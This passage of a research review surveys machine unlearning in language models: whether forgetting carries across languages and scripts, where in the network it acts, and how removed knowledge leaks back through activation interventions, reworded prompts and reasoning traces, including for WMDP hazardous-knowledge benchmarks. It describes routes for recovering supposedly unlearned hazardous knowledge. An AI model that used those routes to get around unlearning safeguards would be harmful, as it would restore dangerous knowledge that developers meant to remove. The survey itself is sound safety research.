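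One of those authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, has won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. After English unlearning, the model answered an English question about his awards with an invented "Pearl of the Persia award", but still named the Prix Goncourt in French. French unlearning affected both languages. The model gave a garbled award in English and kept repeating fragments of the author's name in French. It's hard to call that a cleaner removal, because some of what looks like forgetting in a second language may just be damage to the model.

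Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, also taught the facts in ten languages and unlearned them in one, but found a much wider spread. They used Llama-3.1-8B and facts about events after its release. They paired each fact to forget with a similar one to keep, such as matching facts about two hurricanes from the same season. The table shows how much the model's written answers overlapped with the correct ones, from 0 to 1, averaged over all choices of unlearning language.

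| Model | Target facts, unlearning language | Target facts, other languages | Retained facts, unlearning language | Retained facts, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.766 | 0.766 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| Retain-only | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| GradDiff | 0.074 | 0.144 | 0.231 | 0.214 |
| NPO | 0.081 | 0.111 | 0.739 | 0.391 |
| SimNPO | 0.147 | 0.164 | 0.779 | 0.433 |

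Shao and colleagues call the spread of forgetting incomplete because the models did better on the target facts in other languages than in the unlearning language. But those scores are still below the retain-only model's 0.208, so average residual access ($R$) in the other languages was negative, meaning the methods suppressed too much on average. Some knowledge could still leak through individual pairs of languages. After unlearning in Bengali with GradDiff, the model scored 0.519 on the target facts in English, but after unlearning in English it scored only 0.009 in Bengali.

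This spread also damaged the retained facts. NPO hardly changed the score on them in the unlearning language, where the model was also training on them, but cut it roughly in half in the other nine languages, from 0.763 to 0.391. Scores on the target facts fell much further, so the forgetting was partly selective, but a developer who checked retained facts only in the unlearning language would miss the damage.

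In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues tried to make the target facts unavailable in one language while keeping them available in the others. They describe this as a stress test, and it is unlikely to come up in a privacy request. Every method failed. The score in the other languages dropped from 0.807 to 0.179 or lower.

I think the strength of the unlearning explains a good part of the difference between Farashah's results and Shao's. Farashah and colleagues unlearned two authors, and their NPO models kept most of the facts they were meant to keep, while the forgetting spread little to other languages. Shao's models forgot more facts and also lost a lot of knowledge they were meant to keep elsewhere. Farashah and colleagues also found that unintended losses followed the same pattern across languages as the forgetting. Stronger unlearning probably spreads both. Skow and colleagues controlled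 for this by comparing methods at the same level of forgetting in the unlearning language, which makes their comparison fairer than most.

How forgetting is scored also matters. Farashah and colleagues divided the probability of the correct answer after unlearning by its probability before. With one unlearning method, unlearning in English left a ratio of 0.38 in Russian, and unlearning in Russian left a ratio of 0.20 in English. Both ratios suggest that forgetting carried over to the other language. But they don't subtract the probability that a retain-only model would give the correct answer, so it's unclear how much knowledge was left.

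*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) used TOFU's statistical test instead, which a model either passes or fails. Most methods failed it across languages. But most of them had also failed when the unlearning and the questions were both in English, so these failures are weak evidence about whether forgetting carries over between languages. A pass-or-fail test also gives the same result for a method that removes 80% of the knowledge in Spanish as for one that removes none.

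The choice of score may affect whether forgetting seems to carry over better from English to other languages or the reverse. Lizzo and Heck found that unlearning in English carried over better, and Xiang found the same for several language pairs. Farashah and colleagues instead reported that unlearning in French and Russian affected English more than unlearning in English affected those languages. However, their ratio counts any loss of probability as forgetting, including loss from general damage to the model, and unlearning in English did the least general damage of the ten languages. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by an average of 0.55 after unlearning in English, 0.73 after Russian and 1.02 after French.

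Averages for each language can hide facts that survive in only some languages, so *Knowledge Beyond Language* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) followed each fact across languages. The researchers invented 200 people, taught Llama-3.1-8B 19 facts about each in eight languages, then made it unlearn some of the people in all eight at once. Their persistence score is the share of facts the model gets wrong in one language but right in another. With NPO, persistence among the eight languages averaged 15% when the model had two people to forget, 37% with six and 31% with ten. In Spanish and Afrikaans, which the researchers used for neither teaching nor unlearning, persistence was 10% to 15%, probably because the model had learned less in those languages.

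These figures include some lucky guesses, and possibly some facts that the model never learned properly in the first language, but they show that unlearning facts in many languages doesn't guarantee that they disappear from all of them. English was the most informative language to test, because when the model got a fact wrong in English, it got it right in another of the eight languages only 7% to 17% of the time. But Hwang and colleagues had unlearned the facts in the other languages too, so this result doesn't justify testing only in English after English-only unlearning.

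Translation can create a gap between languages that has nothing to do with unlearning. In Farashah's French question about Al-Kuwaiti, the translation software changed his surname to "Al-Koweïtien", which could make forgetting harder to transfer between French and English. Hwang and colleagues left names untranslated, which avoids this problem but may make transfer look easier than it would be for people whose names change between scripts. A model's answers can also switch languages after unlearning. In one example from *μ²-Bench* (2026), a model that had answered "wolves" before unlearning gave the highest probability to the Spanish word "lobos" afterwards. A test that checks only for the English word would count this fact as forgotten.

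Whether a correct answer in French counts as a failure depends on what the developer asked for. Suppose a model learned Quill's birthplace separately from English and French texts, and the forget set contains only the English ones. A model trained only on the retain set would still know the birthplace from the French texts, so a correct answer in French would be consistent with the strict definition of unlearning. But Quill would presumably want the fact gone from both languages, so a privacy request has to cover the fact and not just particular texts.

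Changes to broad behaviors seem to carry over to other languages more easily than the loss of individual facts. Farashah and colleagues also trained a model in English to choose "Unknown" instead of national stereotypes in multiple-choice questions. It then chose far fewer stereotypes in all ten languages. They attribute this to shared representations. A simpler possibility is that the model learned to pick "Unknown" in general, which it could do in any language without losing any particular association.

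### Script and wording

Even within one language, a model can still give an unlearned answer when the question is written in a different script. Skow and colleagues made a model unlearn facts using Hindi questions in the Latin alphabet, with the answers in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. They asked in Hindi which genre Kalkidan Abera, another fictional TOFU author, mainly writes in. After unlearning, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in Latin script, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in Devanagari.

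The same pattern appeared over 16 training runs and 318 facts. Unlearning raised the prediction loss on the answer more when the test questions used the same script as the unlearning questions than when they used the other script. The difference was 6.05 with SimNPO and 8.26 with RMU. Loss is logarithmic, so a difference of 6 means the probability of the answer fell by an additional factor of about 400. The meaning, language and answers were the same in both scripts, so the unlearning must have depended heavily on the form of the question.

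Other studies found milder effects of script. Lizzo and Heck report that unlearning in English transferred better to Hindi and Chinese written in the Latin alphabet than to the same languages in their usual scripts. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that forgetting often carried over between closely related languages but could weaken considerably across scripts. In *μ²-Bench*, the effect depended on the score. With NPO on one Gemma 3 model, one score dropped by 65.7% in held-out languages that use the Latin alphabet and by 35.1% in those that use other scripts. A second score, based on meaning, dropped by 11.3% and 13.1%, respectively.

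Grammar may also matter. Farashah and colleagues compared how much forgetting spread between pairs of languages with how different the languages were. Differences in sentence structure were the best predictor, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.40, while differences in sound patterns predicted very little. Even a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation, so a developer couldn't use sentence structure to decide which languages are safe to skip.

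Rewording a question within one language has a smaller effect. After unlearning, Skow's model gave the correct name of one author a probability of 0.827 when the request began with "Tell me" and 0.621 when it began with "What is" and listed the author's details in a different order. In a comparison of nine kinds of paraphrase, questions reworded with a modal verb (a word like "could" or "might") left the answer most accessible. They ranked above the other kinds in 67.6% of comparisons, down from 77.7% before unlearning. This advantage was measured on only 28 questions.

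Shao and colleagues tested three new wordings of each fact and found that they rarely brought forgotten facts back. Scores on the target facts differed from those for the original wording by between −3.7 and +1.6 percentage points. Scores on retained facts changed more, by up to 20.7 points. These results are compatible with Skow's, since an average over several wordings can hide one that works better than the rest. They suggest that paraphrases are a much weaker route to forgotten facts than a change of language or script.

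Shao and colleagues also found that a model recalled less of the target facts when it had to answer in a different language from the question, with the overlap score falling from 0.066 to 0.024. In Xiang's experiment, switching the answer language had helped a great deal. The results probably differ because Xiang's models had learned the facts in one language and did better when they could answer in it, whereas Shao's had learned the facts in all ten languages, so switching had no benefit and added a translation step.

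### Unlearning in more than one language

The obvious remedy is to unlearn in every language the model can use. Skow and colleagues tried this with nine models that had each learned the facts in six languages. A language model judged the written answers.

| Languages used for unlearning | Answers that fully disclose the facts | Gibberish | Fall in probability on retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
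| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
| Best set of three | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

Unlearning in all six languages reduced disclosure the most, although about one answer in seven still revealed the facts in full. It damaged retained facts more than unlearning in the best set of three languages did, but hardly more than unlearning in English alone. The clearer drawback was that the model produced gibberish more than five times as often as it did after English-only unlearning. This may explain some of the fall in disclosure, since an unreadable answer is unlikely to reveal much. The developer also has to translate the whole forget set into every language, which is expensive and may be impossible to do well for rare ones.

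A cheaper approach is to unlearn in a few languages and rely on the effect to spread. Skow's method for choosing them, COVER, doesn't need to see the forget set. It takes harmless examples in every candidate language, runs them through the model and compares the activations. If the model represents a sentence and its translation similarly, unlearning in one language is more likely to reach the other. For a source language $s$ and a target language $t$, the basic version computes

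$$M_{s \to t} = \text{average over } i \text{ of } \Big[\text{sim}(x_i^s, x_i^t) - \max_{j \neq i}\, \text{sim}(x_i^s, x_j^t)\Big]$$

where $x_i^s$ is example $i$ in language $s$. The second term subtracts the similarity to the closest wrong match, since activations can look alike for reasons unrelated to meaning. COVER then scores each set $S$ of source languages by how well it covers the languages $T$ left out:

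$$F(S) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \max_{s \in S} M_{s \to t}$$

The maximum matters because two good source languages can be redundant. If English and Spanish both align well with Portuguese and poorly with Japanese, a developer who has already chosen English may gain more by adding Chinese than Spanish, even if Spanish is a stronger source than Chinese on its own. The full version of COVER adds a few more measures of coverage, with weights learned from 180 earlier unlearning results.

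Skow and colleagues compared COVER with the average over all 20 possible sets of three languages out of six. COVER reduced residual access in the other three languages by 7.8% to 27.3% relative to that average. A lot remained even in the best case, Tiny Aya, where residual access fell from 39.2% to 28.5%. In the worst case, Llama, it fell from 48.7% to 44.9%, and the result varied so much with the order of the training data that the gain may not be real. Reusing the best set from an earlier request worked better for Llama, lowering residual access by 11.3 points instead of 3.8.

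In written answers, COVER led to less full disclosure than choosing the three strongest languages individually on Llama (25.7% versus 32.4%) and Aya (25.6% versus 29.8%), and tied on Qwen. But about half of each model's answers still disclosed at least part of a fact. The gains were also smaller on real news articles with human translations. When the test started from the beginning of an article, COVER reduced residual access by 6.1% for Aya and 2.6% for Qwen. When it started partway through, the reductions were 2.0% and 0.9%. Choosing the languages well therefore helps, but it falls far short of blocking access to unlearned knowledge through other languages.

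Lizzo and Heck also found that unlearning in several languages at once improved forgetting in every language they left out. Their method, which finds and removes the part of the weights that encodes the target facts, was the only one to pass TOFU's test across languages. Newer models did better than their predecessors, which suggests that forgetting spreads further in models with stronger multilingual abilities.

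A method that does well on one score may do less well on another. LingTea, which Choi, Min and Choo proposed in 2024, changes how the model is trained on what it should keep. In the *μ²-Bench* experiment on Gemma 3, it lowered the first score by 54% to 57% in held-out languages. The drop was almost the same across scripts, and for languages with a lot of training text and those with little. LingTea lowered the score based on meaning by only 1.6% to 8.1%.

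## Where in the network does unlearning act, and why do some routes survive it?

Unlearning often changes how a model gets from a question to an answer while leaving much of the knowledge in its weights. The best evidence is that researchers have recovered missing answers by intervening inside unlearned models, without teaching the models anything. It is much less clear where in the network unlearning acts. One explanation for why multi-step questions succeed is that unlearning disrupts the middle of the network and misses the later part, but a separate analysis found that the later part changed most.

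### Turning activations into words

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3 8B. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP part, which works on each token separately and seems to do much of the looking up of facts. Both add their results to the list:

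$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is a token's hidden activation after layer $\ell$, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the contributions of attention and the MLP. The model predicts the next token from the last token's activation after the final layer.

Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so once a model has worked out the first hop, it has to retrieve the second fact in the layers that remain. If the model writes down the intermediate answer, that answer becomes part of the input and passes through all the layers, including the early ones.

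PatchScopes is a method for finding out what an activation represents. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used it on prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They copied the activation at "Imagine" from one layer and put it in place of a dummy word in a second prompt, which otherwise contained names followed by short descriptions. The model continued the second prompt by describing whatever the activation represented. If it described John Lennon, it had identified the performer by that layer, but it hadn't necessarily used the name to answer. PatchScopes may also miss a name that is present in a form it can't read.

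### One fact at two depths

Shah and colleagues used PatchScopes to explain why unlearned models kept a larger share of their correct answers on multi-step questions than on direct ones. They compared a direct prompt about the author of *The Shining* with a two-hop prompt that identified the book only by its protagonist, Jack Torrance. With the direct prompt, the answer mostly became readable in the middle layers. With the two-hop prompt, *The Shining* appeared in layers 1 to 11 and Stephen King in layers 12 to 32. Shah and colleagues suggest that unlearning mainly disrupts the middle layers, where the model retrieves answers to direct questions, and often leaves the path used for two-hop questions intact.

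Shah and colleagues call this a candidate explanation, and it has some gaps. They took the readings before unlearning, so the readings show where the model found its answers but not what unlearning changed. Layers 12 to 32 also include much of the middle of the network, so damage there should affect the second hop too. And accuracy rose with the number of hops even for in-context unlearning and ULD, which don't change the main model's weights, so damage to one set of layers can't explain the pattern in those cases.

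The idea that the two hops happen at different depths has better support. Biran and colleagues studied six models with between 6.9 and 70 billion parameters. When Llama 3 8B answered a two-hop prompt correctly, the linking name first became readable at layer 9 on average and the answer at layer 13 or 14. When the model could produce both facts separately but failed to combine them, the averages were about layers 12 and 17. These averages leave out the many cases where PatchScopes never found the name.

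The researchers then fed activations from later layers back into earlier ones, so the models could use the knowledge in those earlier layers again. For 32% to 66% of the failed prompts, depending on the model and the position in the prompt, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. Since the researchers counted the best choice for each prompt, the method isn't a practical way to improve a model. But the result suggests that models can fail at the second hop because the remaining layers can't supply the fact.

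The closest causal test of Shah's idea comes from knowledge editing. In *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) compared how GPT-J recalled the same fact in a direct prompt and as the second hop of a longer one. In the longer prompt, the signal for the linking name peaked in layers 15 to 17 and the signal for the answer in layers 21 to 24. Weakening the linking name's signal in layers 17 to 19 made the right answer less likely, while weakening an unrelated word's signal had no significant effect. Answers to direct prompts hardly depended on the subject's signal at that position.

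Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-J retrieves a fact from shallow layers when the question names its subject, and from deeper layers when the model must first infer the subject. An edit to the shallow layers therefore leaves the old answer available to two-hop questions. This agrees with the earlier finding that editing layer 5 of GPT-J rarely changed the answer when the edited fact was the second hop. Editing both shallow and deeper layers worked better than editing shallow layers alone. Unlearning could also miss the deeper layers, but the two are only loosely comparable, because these editing methods change a few chosen layers while gradient ascent and NPO can change all of them.

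An experiment with a much smaller model suggests how a fact could become usable at one depth but not another. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model from scratch on made-up facts and on two-hop questions that used only some of those facts. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions when the second fact had been used in the two-hop training questions. When it hadn't, accuracy stayed near chance however long the model trained, even though the model could state the fact when asked directly.

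The reason seems to be that direct questions give the upper layers little to learn. The lower layers had already found the answer by layer 5, so the upper layers only had to convert it into output and never learned to look up the fact from a linking name. Training the upper layers to do this lookup substantially raised accuracy on the failed questions.

If large models work the same way, they can use a fact in a two-hop question only when training has, in effect, taught it twice. Stephen King's authorship of *The Shining* probably appears in enough contexts for that, but many obscure facts don't. Unlearning with direct questions could then remove one copy of a fact and miss the other. This extrapolates from a tiny model that hadn't unlearned anything.

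### Can models take the second step unaided?

A second lookup in the later layers only helps if models can combine facts without writing out the steps, and they often can't. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) found strong evidence of hidden two-step reasoning for certain kinds of relation, where models used it on more than 80% of prompts. On average, though, the evidence was substantial for the first step but moderate for the second, and only the first step improved with model size.

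Balesni, Korbak and Evans (*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, 2024) ruled out shortcuts by fine-tuning four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. When asked where Russ's spouse was born, the models did well if they could write out the steps, but no better than chance if they had to answer immediately. They could combine two facts without written steps when both had appeared in the same training document, or when one was a real fact from their original training.

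Balesni and colleagues also tested whether models failed because their layers stored the facts in the wrong order. They trained Llama 3 8B to store the first fact of each pair in its lower layers and the second in higher layers, the order required to answer a two-hop question, but it still failed. If order had been the only problem, accuracy should have been around 50% even without this training, because about half of the pairs would have been in the right order by chance.

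This makes it harder to explain why Shah and colleagues also found multi-step leaks on TOFU, since their models had learned about its fictional authors through fine-tuning. TOFU's answers sometimes mention several facts together, which may be enough for a model to connect them. The models might also have used shortcuts or written out some of the steps.

Longer chains don't fit a simple sequence of lookups either. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE. When Llama knew each of the facts a question required, it correctly answered 609 of 1,029 two-hop questions and 275 of 672 four-hop questions. On two-hop questions, the linking name became readable before the answer, as expected. On four-hop questions, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, while the first linking name didn't become readable at the subject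 until layer 5.6.

Liu and colleagues think that the wording of a question can lead the model to a likely answer before it has resolved all the links, which they compare to intuition. In GPT-J, disturbing the early activations at the last few tokens affected the answer more than disturbing those at the subject, especially on longer chains. In Llama, the last tokens mattered much less. Some of the three-hop answers in Shah's experiment could have arisen this way, without a separate lookup for each hop.

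Newer models are much better at hidden reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026) tested whether models could answer questions such as "Which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death?" without writing out any steps. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% and 34%.

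Gemini did this with a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after each question, which allowed it more computation. Without the count, it scored 46% and 18%. The test couldn't completely rule out that Gemini sometimes reasoned in text that it didn't return, but the gap is large enough that results from older or smaller models probably understate how well a current model could use a multi-step route. All the models tested scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

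### What changes after unlearning?

Xiang and colleagues compared activations before and after unlearning, which Shah's analysis didn't do. They gave Qwen2.5-7B the same TOFU question in two languages and measured how similar its activations were at each layer. The activations stayed very similar through the early and middle layers, which suggests that the model uses a shared representation of the question's meaning. They diverged in the later layers, where the model prepares output in a particular language.

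Xiang and colleagues compared a model's activations on the same question before and after unlearning, and found that the activations stayed close until the later layers. The main change therefore seems to come when the model turns what it has retrieved into an answer. If so, the meaning shared across languages could survive unlearning in one language and remain available through another.

The similarity scores are only suggestive, as Xiang and colleagues acknowledge. Even unrelated questions produced similar activations, and similar activations don't prove that the model retrieved the same fact. For Chinese questions, a second analysis, which reduced the activations to two dimensions, clearly separated the original model from the unlearned one by layer 10, so the change wasn't confined to the last few layers.

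In that second analysis, the unlearned model also differed clearly from the base model, which was never trained on any of the authors. Xiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the knowledge was reorganized or suppressed rather than removed. But the unlearned model had also been trained on 198 authors it was meant to remember, so it would differ from the base model even after perfect erasure. A model trained only on those 198 would have been a fairer comparison.

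Reversing the change that unlearning made to the activations provides much stronger evidence. This restored about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. The researchers estimated the change without using the forgotten authors, so the intervention didn't supply the missing facts. Random changes of the same size restored much less. Since the authors are fictional, most of the recovered knowledge must still have been in the weights.

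These percentages are probably the most that this intervention could recover, because Xiang and colleagues used the forget set to choose its settings. Some of the recovered answers may also be lucky guesses. The experiments used models with 7 and 9 billion parameters, each trained to forget two authors. Most experiments used DPO, but gradient ascent and NPO gave similar results.

Xiang's results are hard to reconcile with Shah's explanation. If unlearning mostly changes the later layers, it should do the most damage to the second hop, which Shah and colleagues think survives. The choice of unlearning method may explain some of the conflict. With DPO, a model could plausibly learn to output "I don't know" through changes to its final layers alone, whereas RMU targets a layer that the developer chooses, so there may be no single place where unlearning acts.

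### Key words and differences between methods

Another explanation doesn't depend on layers. Unlearning may make a model respond less to the words in a question that used to lead it to the answer. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, tested this using only prompts and outputs. They removed each token $x_i$ from a question $x$ in turn and measured how much this lowered the average log probability, $LP$, of the model's answer $y$:

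$$C(x_i, y) = LP(x, y) - LP(x \setminus \{x_i\}, y)$$

The key words are the tokens with the largest positive values. The table shows how often models relied on roughly the same key words after unlearning as before, averaged over six unlearning methods.

| Questions about | Model still answers correctly | Model has forgotten the answer |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 70% | 35% |
| Harry Potter | 50% | 28% |
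| WMDP biology | 24% | 18% |

This comparison is partly circular. Zhang and colleagues calculated the key words for whatever answer the model gave, and a wrong answer will depend on different words from the right one. The loss of focus could therefore be a result of forgetting rather than its cause.

They also changed the prompts to draw attention back to the original key words, without changing the weights. On average, this recovered 51% of the forgotten news answers and 31% of the Harry Potter ones. Recovery varied greatly by unlearning method, with 9.5% of the news answers recovered after RMU and 83.3% after task vectors. Some of the recovery may be luck, since the researchers tried several versions of each prompt. Repeatedly sampling answers to the unchanged prompts recovered 34% of the news answers and 15% of the Harry Potter ones.

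If unlearning works through particular words, an indirect question could avoid it by using different ones. This would fit the finding that a model can lose a fact in one script and keep it in another. It would also explain why in-context unlearning fails on multi-step questions in much the same way as methods that change the weights. But the key-word experiment didn't test multi-step questions, so applying its result to them is still a guess.

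The effect of intervening on activations also depends on the unlearning method. A small 2026 comparison used six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B, which scored 73.2% on WMDP's biology questions before unlearning. The intervention raised the RMU version's score from 28.0% to 53.9%, and the score of a version made with a related method from 34.3% to 57.9%. The score of a version trained to say "I don't know" rose only from 34.9% to 42.1%, and two other versions showed no confirmed recovery. The NPO version's score rose by about 30 points, but its written answers were incoherent whatever the question.

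Higher multiple-choice scores also overstated how much usable knowledge came back. In a small sample of questions where the RMU version's choice had changed, only 40% of its written answers gave reasoning that supported the right option. Removing the general habit of refusing didn't improve the score in the one version where the experimenter could do so cleanly, so refusal alone didn't explain the missing knowledge.

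### Suppressed or erased?

If an intervention adds no facts and the model then gives answers it couldn't have guessed, those facts were still in the weights. If the model still can't answer, the facts may be gone, or the intervention may have failed to recover them. We therefore can't conclude that unlearning erased the half of the knowledge that Qwen didn't regain, or that it worked fully in the two Llama versions with no confirmed recovery.

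The evidence for suppression is strong for the fictional authors in Xiang's experiments. It is weaker for WMDP because there is no retain-only model for measuring how much an intervention might improve guessing. For multi-step questions about famous people, the evidence is mostly accuracy scores and layer readings taken before unlearning. These are correlations, and the interventions that support them used edited or unchanged models, not unlearned ones.

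A model could also lose a fact in one place and keep it in another. Unlearning might destroy the copy used to answer direct questions but miss a deeper copy that a two-hop question could still reach. The fact would then be erased from part of the network but only suppressed in the model as a whole. To test this, researchers would need to trace direct and two-hop questions through the same model before and after unlearning, and through a retain-only model.

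## Do long reasoning and running code bring removed knowledge back?

Long reasoning and running code can both bring removed knowledge back, though the evidence comes from fairly small models. Some models write unlearned knowledge into their reasoning even when they leave it out of the final answer. Other models, given time to reason, a code interpreter and feedback on failed attempts, produced 11 of 20 textbook algorithms that researchers had made them unlearn, mostly the simpler ones. It is often unclear whether they worked out an algorithm from scratch or still retained part of it.

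A reasoning model writes a long text, called the reasoning trace, before its final answer. Telling ordinary models to work step by step hardly changed their results on multi-hop questions, but developers train reasoning models to work this way at length. A fact that appears halfway through the trace can affect everything the model writes after it.

### Leaks in the reasoning trace

*Reasoning Model Unlearning* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applied RMU to two reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. RMU disrupts a model's activations for forget-set text. The smaller model's accuracy on WMDP's questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 61.8% to 30.7%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. But 19.7% of its reasoning traces still leaked sensitive content, as did 31.2% of the larger model's.

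Another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, sorted each trace into one of four categories, depending on whether it was irrelevant to the question, added relevant knowledge, correctly ruled out a wrong option, or pointed to the right answer. Only irrelevant traces counted as successful unlearning. The other three categories counted as leaks and together make up the 19.7%.

Some of these leaks may not reflect surviving knowledge, because a model that had never learned the subject could still rule out an implausible option. Without a retain-only model, we don't know how often it would. The totals also don't show how many leaking traces ended in a wrong answer, so some may belong to questions that the model still got right. Before unlearning, the same grading found leaks in 72.5% of the 8-billion-parameter model's traces, so about 27% as many remained afterward. In its final answers, the model kept about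 15% of its lead over guessing.

Suppressing the reasoning barely helped. Wang and colleagues first made the smaller model start its reply with an empty reasoning section, which left the leak rate at 18.9%. They think this gives little control in subjects like biology, where an answer often doesn't need much reasoning. They also tried penalizing words such as "wait" and "but", which reasoning models use when they reconsider. That left the rate at 19.6%, probably because the penalty applied after short passages, whereas these words tend to appear after longer reasoning.

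An unlearned model can even reveal more when it skips its reasoning. In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) added reasoning traces to TOFU's questions about fictional authors and trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on them. They then tried several unlearning methods and let the model answer with full, shortened or no reasoning. One method trained it to write "I don't know" in place of both the reasoning and the answer. With full reasoning, the model seemed to have forgotten everything by the fourth pass through the training data, but with little or no reasoning, its answers still overlapped heavily with the correct ones.

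A likely explanation is that the model had learned to refuse as part of its written reasoning, so skipping the reasoning also skipped the refusal. The suppression would then depend on the form of the output, much as unlearning in one script can fail in another. *STaR* (2026) therefore recommends testing unlearned models with full, shortened and no reasoning.

### Training on the traces

Unlearning aimed only at the final answer leaves the reasoning trace largely intact. In one experiment, Yoon and colleagues trained the model to answer "I don't know" about two authors but excluded the traces from the training loss. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more forgetting, the model scored 0.92 for its answers and 0.08 for its traces. No score on this scale clearly marks ignorance, since even a model that had never seen these authors produced answers with a word overlap of 0.40, compared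 with 0.74 after training on them.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, R²MU, applies RMU to the reasoning as well. They split each forget-set text into segments, have the model reason about each one, and push the activations for that reasoning towards a random vector. A further term keeps the activations for mathematical reasoning close to their original values:

$$L = L_{\text{RMU}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{trace}} + \beta\, L_{\text{math}}$$

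The weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly the method disrupts the unwanted reasoning, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it protects the rest. The table gives results in percent for the two models. The last column is the average score on three demanding tests of mathematics and science.

| Model | Method | Traces that leak | Correct final answers | Reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Before unlearning | 72.5 | 61.8 | 52.7 |
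| 8 billion | RMU | 19.7 | 30.7 | 49.5 |
| 8 billion | R²MU without the math term | 1.0 | 32.4 | 0.0 |
| 8 billion | R²MU | 1.0 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
| 14 billion | Before unlearning | 86.5 | 75.7 | 65.7 |
| 14 billion | RMU | 31.2 | 30.6 | 48.9 |
| 14 billion | R²MU without the math term | 0.8 | 31.0 | 16.9 |
| 14 billion | R²MU | 0.0 | 30.7 | 63.0 |

R²MU nearly eliminated the leaks and, with the math term, kept most of the models' reasoning ability. General knowledge scores still fell from 53.0% to 46.4% on the smaller model and from 73.4% to 68.4% on the larger one, about as much as with RMU alone.

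R²MU looks more damaging in *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026), which later tested it on the fictional authors. It prevented every leak in the answers, but the model's reasoning became incoherent on 95% to 100% of the forget-set questions. In the paper's example, the model repeated fragments and never reached an answer. A combined score for the knowledge the model should have kept dropped from 0.787 to between 0.549 and 0.585.

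This is not very surprising, because R²MU trains the model to have meaningless activations when it reasons about the forget set. In the earlier result, gibberish would presumably have counted as "irrelevant", so a leak rate near zero doesn't show that the model can still reason sensibly about the subject. However, the two studies used different material, and R²MU is sensitive to its settings. Wang and colleagues found that a large $\alpha$ sharply reduced mathematical ability, so better tuning might have avoided some of the collapse.

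Maccoby and Wang propose a system that leaves the weights unchanged and uses a small classifier to check the trace sentence by sentence. When the classifier flags a leak, the system cuts the trace at that point, inserts a learned vector that steers the model towards a refusal, and lets the model continue. No forget-set answer leaked, and the knowledge score stayed at 0.771 or above. The system also blocked every leaking answer to new questions that each drew on about three forgotten facts, although its score for clean traces fell to 0.92 in the worst case. It is designed to suppress the facts, which all remain in the weights, so it works only against users who can't bypass the filter.

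Li, Chen and Ding (2026) point out in *CiPO* that a model that consistently refuses to discuss someone reveals that something about them was unlearned. Their method has the model invent a different answer and plausible reasoning that leads to it, then trains the model to prefer these to the original answer and reasoning. For a real person, though, an invented birthplace may be no better than a refusal.

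### What a leaking trace proves

If a fact is missing from a model's answer but appears in its reasoning trace, it is natural to infer that the weights still hold it. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, tested how far the usual measurement supports this inference. They taught a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model about 60 fictional authors, each with a distinctive phrase, and trained it to repeat the author's biography in its reasoning. They then applied the unlearning method NPO to the answers only. When they gave the model the first six tokens of a phrase, the full phrase appeared in 60% of its answers and 83% of its traces, a gap of 23 percentage points.

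They next replaced the model's own trace with a short neutral opening line, without changing the weights. The phrase appeared in only 37% of answers, but with a different random seed, the same replacement raised the figure to 100%. On another model, the marker that ends the reasoning was often missing, so the grader recorded few leaks in the traces even though every answer contained the phrase.

Li and colleagues conclude that the gap neither proves nor rules out hidden memory in the weights. Their caution about using the gap as a measurement is fair, because the gap depends on how the model generates and formats its text. But the prompt supplied only the start of an invented phrase, so when a trace completed it, the rest almost certainly came from the weights. A leak about real or technical subjects is more ambiguous, because the model might have inferred the answer.

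### Reinventing an algorithm

Algorithms are a good test of whether reasoning can rebuild what unlearning removed, because an algorithm can in principle be worked out from the problem it solves, while a fact like a person's birthplace can't be worked out without clues. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) separately unlearned 20 textbook algorithms, using three models (Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Gemma-4-12B). After each unlearning, they gave the model programming problems that called for the removed algorithm.

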